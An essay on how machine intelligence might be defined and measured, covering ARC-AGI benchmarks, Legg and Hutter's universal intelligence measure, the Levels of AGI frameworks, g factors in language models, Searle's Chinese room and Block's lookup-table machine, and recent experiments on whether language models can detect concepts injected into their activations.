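Chollet's definition helps distinguish between two kinds of help from a harness. A harness can keep a record of the game so far, or it can supply a method of play, which is knowledge of how to play. The harness built by Zeng and colleagues makes a model work like a physicist, writing a program that represents the game's mechanism, testing it against observations and using it to plan. With this harness, models from mid-2026 scored about 99% on the public games. In Chollet's terms, some of that score comes from priors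 that the engineers supplied, although these priors concern how to investigate a game rather than any particular game.

A high ARC-AGI-3 score is strong evidence of quick adaptation within a game, because the score counts actions. It is weaker evidence about priors, because companies can train their models on the public games and similar ones, and the test cannot detect how much they have done so. Small systems can be more informative here. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on only about a thousand ARC puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44% of the first version's public test. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built in core knowledge by hand, used no neural network, and scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Both systems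 do much worse than the leaders, but they might still do well on Chollet's formula because they start with so little.

ARC Prize has kept the same standard while replacing each solved version of its benchmark with a harder one, though the replacements can look like the AI effect. It says that its benchmarks have to advance as AI does, and that they measure the remaining gap between AI and a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Solving one set of puzzles was never supposed to meet that standard, but it is so demanding that somebody can always propose another skill to check. The best models now match or beat people on the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 was built to test, and anyone who thought those abilities were what intelligence required should count this as a success.

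### People who cannot remember, animals that need not learn, models that have stopped

If intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, someone who can no longer acquire them should have lost it. Henry Molaison, known to psychologists as H.M., had a brain operation for epilepsy in 1953 and could not form lasting memories of new events afterwards. He forgot conversations within minutes of their ending, yet he could reason and converse well, and he scored above average on an intelligence test two years after the operation. He even got better with practice at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember practising.

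It would be absurd to say that he was no longer intelligent. He qualifies under Gignac and Szodorai's definition, because he could achieve new goals as long as they did not take too long. He also qualifies under the adaptation view if a skill that lasts only a few minutes counts. That is plenty of time to study three examples of an ARC puzzle and complete a fourth grid. The adaptation view should require the ability to deal with something new. Storing the result for later is a separate ability that usually accompanies it.

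Inborn skills pose the opposite problem. The dung beetle's ability to steer by the Milky Way is impressive, but the beetle did not have to learn it. On Chollet's formula, its priors are close to 1 and its generalisation difficulty is close to 0, so it gets almost no credit. The beetle got its skill from evolution, much as Deep Blue got its skill from programmers. The low score seems right for the beetle, because it gets lost when it can't see the sky.

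Not everything inborn is a substitute for intelligence, however. Chollet holds that people learn so quickly because they are born with assumptions about objects, numbers and other minds. Inborn knowledge can be a skill itself or a basis for learning other skills. Only a new task can separate the two, since both produce competent behaviour in familiar surroundings. A falcon's dive may be largely instinctive, but that doesn't show how well the falcon would hunt prey that behaved in a way no falcon had met before.

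The last case is a model, such as AlphaFold, that stops learning when its training ends and its internal settings are fixed. Chollet considers the finished program a product of intelligence and locates the intelligence itself in the training procedure and the people who designed it. That verdict may not apply to general-purpose language models, even though their settings are also fixed while they are in use. GPT-6 Astra learned to play games without being told the rules, and its settings stayed the same while it updated a record of its own observations and reasoning.

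When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, it found that much depends on that record. On one of the games, no leading model had got past the first level using the official harness, which did not retain the model's earlier reasoning. With the reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Before the change, it was rather like Molaison, able to think about what was in front of it but repeatedly losing what it had already worked out. Unless someone saves the record, the skill disappears when the session ends. If Molaison's forgetting did not make him unintelligent, forgetting between sessions is not enough to make a language model unintelligent either.

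## Can specialists and generalists be ranked on one scale?

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, while a chess engine plays only chess, but better than any person. Most people would call the language model more intelligent, but they would need a scale that covers both systems to say by how much. IQ doesn't provide one, because it only compares a person with other people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, object to scoring machines relative to one another in the same way, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the average machine changes as technology advances. They wanted an absolute measure, so that a machine's score would not depend on which other machines existed.

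### Adding up every environment

The measure expresses their verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, in mathematics. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In chess, the observation is the position after the opponent's move, the action is the agent's move, and the reward comes when the agent wins.

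The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, treated simply as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
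- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to be in some language, and the computer that runs the language is called the reference machine.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many equal, nonzero weights cannot add up to a finite total. The unequal weighting also means that the "no free lunch" theorem does not apply.

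Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. With Legg and Hutter's weighting, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

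An environment that is complex in this sense is not necessarily difficult. One with a very long program would have a small weight even if it gave the maximum reward to every agent, including one that did nothing.

### Where a chess engine ends up

Deep Blue's score is "very low", according to *Universal Intelligence*. It plays chess superbly, but the chess environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly in nearly every other environment. Suppose the shortest program for a chess environment, including an opponent as well as the rules, is 1,000 bits long. Perfect play would then add at most 2^−1000 to the score, a decimal with about 300 zeros after the point.

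A far cruder program ranks above Deep Blue. The program keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can learn simple regularities in a huge number of environments, while Deep Blue would miss even trivial ones.

Legg and Hutter then improve the crude program step by step. In one environment the agent earns a reward only if it does the opposite of what it did last time, so it needs to remember its previous action. In another it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a larger one on the way down. A program that looks only one step ahead will nearly always stay at the bottom, while one that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb. Each improvement raises the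 score because it helps in many environments.

So the measure gives a narrow system a low score, but not zero. A nonzero score shows little by itself, though. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one of the computable environments gives full reward forever regardless of what the agent does, so every agent scores above zero, even a program that does nothing. Deep Blue's chess accounts only for what it scores above this minimum.

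A thermostat might outscore Deep Blue on this measure. An environment that rewards an agent for switching the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm has a much shorter program than any for chess, so the measure gives it more weight. The thermostat earns nearly all of the reward available in that environment. Few people who rank a chess engine below a general learner also expect to rank it below a thermostat. Supporters of the measure could still accept the result, since both scores would be tiny and neither machine can do anything else.

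### A change of language can reverse the order

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program in a language with a built-in command for chess could describe the game very briefly, much as English speakers can name it in one word because they already know the rules.

A toy example with four environments and made-up rewards shows how much this can matter. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in environment R and nothing in the other three, while a generalist earns 0.3 in all four.

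| Environment | Bits in language A | Weight | Bits in language B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Q | 3 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.0625 |
| R (the specialist's) | 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.5 |
| S | 5 | 0.03125 | 5 | 0.03125 |
| **Specialist's score** | | **0.0625** | | **0.5** |
| **Generalist's score** | | **about 0.141** | | **about 0.216** |

The generalist scores more than twice as much as the specialist in language A but less than half as much in language B, although neither agent has changed.

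Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. A translation program lets any general-purpose language imitate any other, so changing the language lengthens descriptions by at most the length of the translator. They call this "some protection". But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two. In the toy case, shortening R's description by three bits raised its weight eightfold. Even a very short translator of 100 bits could change weights by a factor of 2^100. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and found that the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

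Leike and Hutter proved that an unnatural choice of language can bring any program's score as close to the maximum as you like, whether the program is a chess engine or does nothing at all. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent does exactly what the chosen program would do, but gives no more reward once the agent does anything else. In a language that gives this environment a very short description, it outweighs nearly everything else in the score.

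The choice of language can also give a general agent a low score. The ideal agent under Legg and Hutter's measure, AIXI, considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but by definition it has the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter showed that if AIXI uses one language and the measure uses another, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that a Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective".

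The choice of language matters much less when the same mathematics is used only to predict a sequence. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a bad language then causes a limited number of extra mistakes. The program keeps seeing more of the sequence, which corrects its predictions. An agent that has to act may never get such corrections. If its language makes it expect ruin whenever it leaves a certain path, it stays on the path and never discovers that the expectation was wrong.

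Leike and Hutter agree that their languages are unnatural, and the language that favours a chess engine has to contain a description of the engine. These are reasons to rule out such languages as rigged, but nobody has managed to say in general what makes a language natural. One attempt looked for languages that most others could imitate with short programs, but the calculation had no solution. Another proposal would accept only languages that translate briefly to and from some standard one, which leaves open how to choose the standard.

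I think the theorem undermines the idea of an absolute scale more than it undermines Deep Blue's ranking. In any language a computer scientist would be likely to pick, chess is a complicated special case, so a chess engine scores very low. But that low score depends partly on a human judgement about which tasks are basic. Chollet makes that judgement openly when he limits his scope to tasks that matter to people.

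### Ability, wherever it came from

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real machine, because it depends on shortest programs, as Chollet's formula does. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition, not a test, and suggest approximating it by trying an agent on a large random sample of environments. A practical version would replace K with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already does something similar with letter sequences. One of its easier items is "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m". Items are harder when the shortest explanation of the pattern is longer, and the results looked reasonable when people took the test. But it only tests whether people can spot patterns, since they never have to act on anything.

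The score also does not depend on where an ability came from. Leike and Hutter show that a finite table of answers can get arbitrarily close to the top score by storing what AIXI would do for enough steps at the start. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, provided that it works across a huge range of environments. Any machine small enough to build would have to learn to do that, so in practice a high score would be evidence of learning. But the formula does not adjust for built-in knowledge or practice, so it does not measure skill-acquisition efficiency.

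A good score doesn't guarantee usefulness on Earth either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares AIXI with the software in Google's self-driving car. AIXI would do better across environments in general, but nobody would want it to drive the car, because it starts with no knowledge of roads. Much of the human brain is also specialised, in its case for handling signals from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might outscore us.

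### Two axes instead of one number

A different approach is to stop combining performance and generality. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind of which Legg is also an author, put them on separate axes. They measure performance against people, and generality by the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. The table has a column for narrow systems and another for general ones, and these are some of the examples it gave in 2023:

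| Level of performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging: at least equal to an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
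| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | None yet |

Levels 2 and above compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the lowest it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The language models of September 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but were only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they were Emerging overall.

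The table rates AlphaFold at level 5 for performance but classes it as narrow, so the rating doesn't imply that it can do anything else. The table also leaves some pairs of systems unranked. Stockfish is above the ChatGPT of 2023 in performance but below it in generality, and ranking them by intelligence requires deciding how much breadth makes up for a given loss of skill. Legg and Hutter's formula sets that trade-off implicitly, through the programming language chosen to measure each task's complexity.

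Level 0 doesn't fit the other levels. Morris and colleagues say they judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. A calculator is better at arithmetic than every human, so by that standard it should be Superhuman Narrow, like Stockfish. They put it at level 0 instead, presumably because calling a calculator AI seems wrong. That instinct is sensible, and it would also keep a thermostat out of the Superhuman row, but it relies on something other than performance, such as whether the task has a short, known rule.

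To qualify for the general column, a system must perform a wide range of tasks, including what Morris and colleagues call metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. This requirement brings in part of the adaptation view, and it means that a bundle of a thousand specialist programs would not qualify. The system does not need consciousness or a body, although Morris and colleagues accept that physical abilities would make it more general.

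*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses several definitions of AGI and rates the table highly for treating generality explicitly. It also finds that someone still has to specify how human percentiles translate into levels, and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. Those choices remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the framework, and the framework would grade that laboratory's products.

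### Degrees of generality

Two columns describe breadth only coarsely. A car that drives itself through a city and a program that plays only Go would both be narrow, though the car handles far more varied situations. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees and propose six levels.

| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
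|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | – |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A family of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | – |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in every domain | – |

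According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues grade general systems by the minimum level of performance they reach across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade them by the number and variety of tasks they master.

AlphaZero could be placed at either of two levels, depending on whether the system being rated is its learning procedure or a trained player. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give playing board games as an example of level G.2, which fits the learning procedure, but each trained player belongs at G.1.

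A system's level also depends on how tasks are divided up. The table counts driving as one domain, but driving involves reading signs, predicting what pedestrians will do and planning a route. Counting these separately might move the car up a level. At the other end of the scale, no individual person reaches G.5, since nobody can do every kind of cognitive work that humans do. The scale may still be reasonable, but when a machine falls short of full generality, it is easy to forget that every individual person does too.

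Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI systems on generality, autonomy, the power to affect the world, and the complexity of the goals they can pursue. Waymo's car rates lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on generality, higher on autonomy and the power to affect the world, and the same on goal complexity. The car can also do physical harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are interested in regulation, and a regulator would be making a serious mistake if it inspected the car less strictly because the car is narrow.

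### What correlated test scores show

Psychologists have a single scale of general ability that seems to work for people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single factor, g, affected performance on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence since then. The correlations are positive across many tests, populations and cultures, and one factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. Estimates of g from different sets of tests agree very closely. g also helps predict school results and job performance.

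A simple formula shows what such a percentage means. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the largest factor accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five tests and no correlation, the share is 20%, because each test accounts for a fifth of the variation. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 60%, and with a perfect correlation it is 100%.

The finding describes differences between people, so it would disappear if everybody had the same scores. It does not measure how many things a person can do, or prove that a single thing in the brain causes the correlations. Godfrey Thomson argued early in the debate that they could arise if each test drew on a large, overlapping sample of many small abilities. Other psychologists think that different abilities help one another develop in childhood. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a well-established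 statistical summary from the idea that g is a cause, which is not well established.

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 correlations between pairs were positive, averaging 0.82. On five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models. In an earlier study of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, Ilić and Gignac found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation.

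Strong correlations between language models' benchmark scores don't establish that the models have more general intelligence than people do. Krakauer's models span several years, and later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. That alone produces strong correlations, just as testing children of different ages together would. The models also learned from much of the same text, and their developers tried to improve their scores on these benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac thought their own result was evidence of general achievement, not intelligence.

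Krakauer also compared models from different periods on four benchmarks. The main factor's share of the variance was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four models from late 2024 and 2025. If the four tests were uncorrelated, the share would still be 25%. He suggests that models built for step-by-step reasoning had begun to specialise, but acknowledges that this is little more than a hint because the later group has only four models.

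None of this gives a chess engine a place on the scale, because a correlation needs at least two scores from each test-taker and the engine has only one. We could enter zeros for every other test, but a population of such systems would not have a g factor. If there are four tests and four specialists, and each specialist scores 1 on its own test and 0 on the rest, the correlation between any two tests is −1/3, because a system that does well on one fails the others. Skill at chess slightly raises our estimate of a person's other abilities, but it might reasonably lower our estimate of a program's.

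A similar trick can also work on broad test batteries. Legg and Hutter point out that human intelligence tests rely on the assumption that the person taking them is not just a collection of programs written for common test questions, which is safe for humans. By 2003, researchers had written a program of this kind that could get a respectable IQ score but was almost useless for anything else.

### Uneven abilities and the claim of general intelligence

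In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors, who argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They said general intelligence requires sufficient breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection, mastery of every subject, or a mind that works like ours. No human is an expert in everything, so they thought it unfair to require that of a machine. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied that statistical approximation is not general intelligence.

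The two sides disagree about the definition as well as the facts. The reply concerns how models produce their answers, which Morris and colleagues would treat as irrelevant to the definition. Someone who accepts their approach can still doubt the claim in *Nature*, because a model's abilities may be too uneven across tasks to count as general.

Similar claims followed the release of GPT-6 Astra that September. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, takes the disagreement as proof that the threshold has not been crossed. That doesn't follow, because people who use different definitions can disagree about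 a machine however capable it is.

The article's reliability figures are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about 12 hours on its own at a 50% success rate, but only tasks of about 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. The article also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly, and lost $62,000 in four months. A person who could do advanced mathematics might also run a shop badly, but would probably know when the rent was due.

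*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tried to measure this unevenness. It defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divided human cognition into ten broad abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both models are now old, so these totals reveal little about current ones. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. Henry Molaison, who had severe amnesia, would have lost the same marks, although he was still intelligent.

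A total like this lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 on four abilities, and another scores 0.7 on all of them. The first has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.7. But if systems are scored by their weakest ability, as they might be when a job needs all four, the first scores 0 and the second 0.7. Morris and colleagues take a middle position by requiring a minimum level on most tasks, which allows a few failures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework that builds on theirs, starts from a list of the abilities that make up human cognition and calls for better comparisons with human performance on them.

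How to treat an uneven profile matters a great deal for language models, which have many abilities to combine, but it doesn't affect AlphaFold's score. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten abilities, and predicting protein structures is not among them, so AlphaFold and a thermostat would both score 0%.

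## Does intelligence require understanding or self-awareness?

A machine's awareness does not affect its rating on the scales proposed by Legg and Hutter and by Morris and colleagues. People who believe intelligence requires awareness think these scales leave out the most important thing. But breadth and awareness have not always seemed so separate. In 1637 the philosopher René Descartes argued that one could tell a mind from a machine by the breadth of what it could do.

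In *A Discourse on Method*, Descartes thought that two tests would expose a machine that looked like a person and imitated our actions as closely as possible. First, the machine might utter words, and even cry out if someone touched it in a certain place, but it could not arrange words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. Second, it might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it did not act "from knowledge". Descartes called reason "an universal instrument" that helps on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He considered it practically impossible for a machine to have enough parts for every situation in life.

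Descartes did not accept brilliance at one task as evidence of a mind. A clock made of wheels and weights keeps time better than we can. Some animals do certain things better than we do but show no skill at others. Descartes argued that if these skills proved that animals had minds, they would have more reason than any of us and would beat us at everything. His argument assumes that a mind that excels at one thing will excel at everything, which is not true even of people. The students who learned to repeat more than 80 digits did not become better at everything else.

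Descartes linked generality to mind because he thought a machine could be general only by having a separate mechanism for every occasion. A programmable computer can run any number of programs on the same parts. The general-purpose language models of 2026 reply sensibly to nearly anything people type, and they attempt tasks that nobody prepared them for. By Descartes's tests they have reason, though the tests may be wrong. He also believed that the soul could not come from matter, so for him breadth was only the outward sign of a mind. Anyone who denies that a broadly capable machine has a mind now needs evidence other than what it can do.

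### The Chinese room

John Searle, who introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI", offered a famous argument of this kind in 1980. In his thought experiment, an English speaker who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the shapes against the rulebook, follows its instructions, and passes back other symbols. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker is answering, but the person in the room understands none of the Chinese.

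Searle argues that the person does everything a computer does when it runs a program, which is to change symbols into other symbols according to their shapes. If this doesn't give the person any understanding of Chinese, it can't give a computer any either, whatever the program. And since the person's answers are perfect, perfect behaviour is not enough for understanding.

Searle denied only that running a program is sufficient for understanding. He accepted that some machines understand, because he regarded the brain as a biological machine. His argument does not imply any limit on what a computer can do. It applies equally to a chess engine and a language model, so it gives no reason to call one more intelligent than the other.

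The main reply to Searle is that the whole system of person, rulebook and symbols understands Chinese, and the person is only one component, much like the processor in a computer. McDermott made a similar point when he said that a neuron understands nothing. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that one head would then contain two systems, and that we can learn nothing about the other one by asking the English speaker.

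I doubt the thought experiment can settle this. If understanding Chinese means being able to use it properly in any conversation, the system understands it. But if understanding requires the symbols to mean something to somebody, good answers can't prove understanding, and we need an account of what that somebody has to be like.

### A machine that looks up its conversations

In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. Its programmers have written out every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could converse for an hour as well as its programmers could, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

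Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. If two systems gave the same answers to every question, but one worked them out and the other looked them up, only the first would be intelligent. Neither a strict task view nor Legg and Hutter's measure can distinguish between them.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. If there were 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, a 27-turn conversation could go in 10^81 ways, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block answered that a definition of intelligence should correctly classify any machine we can coherently imagine, whether or not we can build it.

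If we treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence rather than its definition, it matters that no real machine can get through an open-ended conversation by looking up every line. A machine that manages such a conversation must be doing something else. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a small task, because a table of chess endings fits on a disk. Good performance is therefore better evidence of intelligent processing when the range of situations is large. Descartes was right that a machine can't have a separate arrangement for every occasion, but wrong to think it had no other way to handle them.

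Block's machine doesn't show that intelligence requires consciousness, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Block denied that the machine was intelligent because it only looks up its replies. If it also felt a slight tingle each time it found the right line, it would have experiences, but Block's reason would be just as good. His argument also gives us no reason to deny that a machine is intelligent if it reasons its way to each reply but feels nothing.

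Searle's and Block's arguments therefore lead to different verdicts on a chess engine. The engine compares possible continuations during a game, which is the kind of work that Block's table doesn't do. On Searle's argument, the engine is still only manipulating symbols and doesn't understand that it is playing chess.

### Does a pocket calculator think?

The philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) argues in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing* that his pocket calculator, "Cal", thinks, because calculating is thinking and Cal calculates. Both premises look obvious, but most people would consider the conclusion absurd. Most of the essay answers people who claim that Cal doesn't really calculate because it lacks something that real thinking requires. Hauser insists that any such requirement must apply to people as well as machines, and argues that the usual ones either exclude people too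 or can't be checked in anyone but oneself.

Hauser argues that if we had to establish that something was conscious before crediting it with thought, we would have to doubt that other people think, since we can't observe their experiences. That doesn't seem to follow. Other people have brains like mine, which developed in the same way. These similarities give me a reason to believe that other people have experiences, and I have no such reason in the case of Cal, Hauser's pocket calculator.

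Searle holds that a computer's symbols mean something to us but nothing to the computer. Hauser suspects that this is the consciousness requirement again, because it is hard to explain "to the computer" without referring to what it is like to be the computer. The philosopher Fred Dretske offered a version that outsiders can check. On his account, a person's word "dog" means dogs because seeing or hearing a real dog can cause the person to use it, and a computer's symbol for dogs lacks this connection. Hauser replies that most of the words in Helen Keller's books would then have meant little or nothing to her, since she was deaf and blind. Numbers are even harder for Dretske to account for, because nobody can see or hear them. If the only connection a thinker needs with numbers is the ability to count something, Cal has it, because it can count key presses.

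The last objection, from Descartes, is that calculation is not thinking when it is the only thing a system can do. Hauser answers with a laptop, "Sparky", that can do many other things but is programmed to add by the same procedure as Cal, so it would be strange to say that only Sparky is calculating. Anyone who disagrees has to explain which other abilities calculation requires, and why.

I find Hauser's argument persuasive about calculation but less so about thinking, because its first premise is open to doubt. Gelernter considered the same device but concluded that arithmetic doesn't need a mind, and Hauser's argument doesn't rule that out. Hauser also uses "thinks" to mean only that Cal has at least one kind of mental state with content, not that it is conscious or has a self. Thinking in this sense wouldn't make Cal intelligent, any more than succeeding at a trivial task would.

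### Three senses of self-awareness

Drever and Gelernter both hold that intelligence requires some kind of self-awareness. A machine could be self-aware in three quite different ways: it could monitor its own states, have a model of itself, or consciously experience itself.

A missile with inertial navigation is a good test of the first. Its accelerometers measure changes in its speed, and its gyroscopes measure how it turns. From a known starting point, its computer adds up the accelerations to get its velocity, and the velocities to get its position. If the missile starts from rest and accelerates at 20 metres per second squared for 3 seconds, it will be moving at 60 metres per second and will have gone 90 metres. It needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the calculated position will be off by 50 metres after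 100 seconds.

According to a popular internet joke, "the missile knows where it is at all times". This is a fair description in the monitoring sense, because the missile keeps a record of its position and speed and uses it to steer. One could call this record a model of the missile's motion, but I would not count it as a self-model, because it contains nothing about what the missile can do, what its goal is or how its guidance works. The missile adds up accelerations to track its motion, but this gives us no reason to think that it feels itself moving.

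| System | Monitors its own states | Has a model of itself | Consciously experiences itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it measures the room | No | No reason to think so |
| Missile with inertial navigation | Yes: position, speed and direction | Only of its own motion | No reason to think so |
| AlphaFold | To some extent: it estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is | No | No reason to think so |
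| Language model | Sometimes, and unreliably | Perhaps: some can predict their own behaviour | Disputed, with no agreed test |
| Adult human | Yes, but incompletely | Yes, but often a mistaken one | Yes |

Monitoring is useful. Biologists can use AlphaFold's confidence estimates to decide which parts of a predicted structure to rely on, and people make better decisions when they recognize the limits of their abilities. But the missile has more of this kind of self-awareness than a chess engine that checks only the board, and few people would call the missile more intelligent. If self-awareness makes something intelligent, it must be self-awareness in one of the other two senses.

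### Can language models report their own internal states?

A language model's fluent descriptions of its own thoughts are poor evidence that it has access to them, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this problem by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report of that state changed too. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in the experiment.

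As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference represented the concept of dust. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report that it detected a thought and name the right concept. It had to report the detection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own words.

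When Lindsey added the pattern at the best place and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 different concepts. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to have detected one. The injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the result. In one failed trial, it denied noticing an injection of "ocean" but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining about injections, just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

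Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could pass this test by noticing that something is odd, without knowing that the oddity is in its own activations. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Claude's activations are not available outside Anthropic, so they used models that anyone can download. Two of these, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, gave results like Claude's on the original test, but both often reported an injected thought in the gaslight condition too. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no interference, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly chose no interference.

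Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that the models lack it. They also point out that accurate reports would not be enough. A rule as simple as a thermostat's might be right every time if it printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. In their view, introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent its own states as states, not merely react to them.

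Later in the year, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They gave three small models the same text in every trial, with ten marked positions, and altered the activations at one position or at none. The models had to name the altered position or answer "none", and the researchers scored only the first thing they produced. The models named the right position in 44%, 54% and 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Random changes of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were not responding only to the size of the change.

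Those averages are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Performance also depended heavily on the position labels. When these were digits in shuffled order, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an alteration.

Zou and colleagues then traced how the models produced their answers by examining attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. One group of heads affected whether the model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different position, the models tended to name that one. Zou and colleagues accept that this may be anomaly detection, but they consider that compatible with introspection as long as the anomaly is internal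 and the report depends on it.

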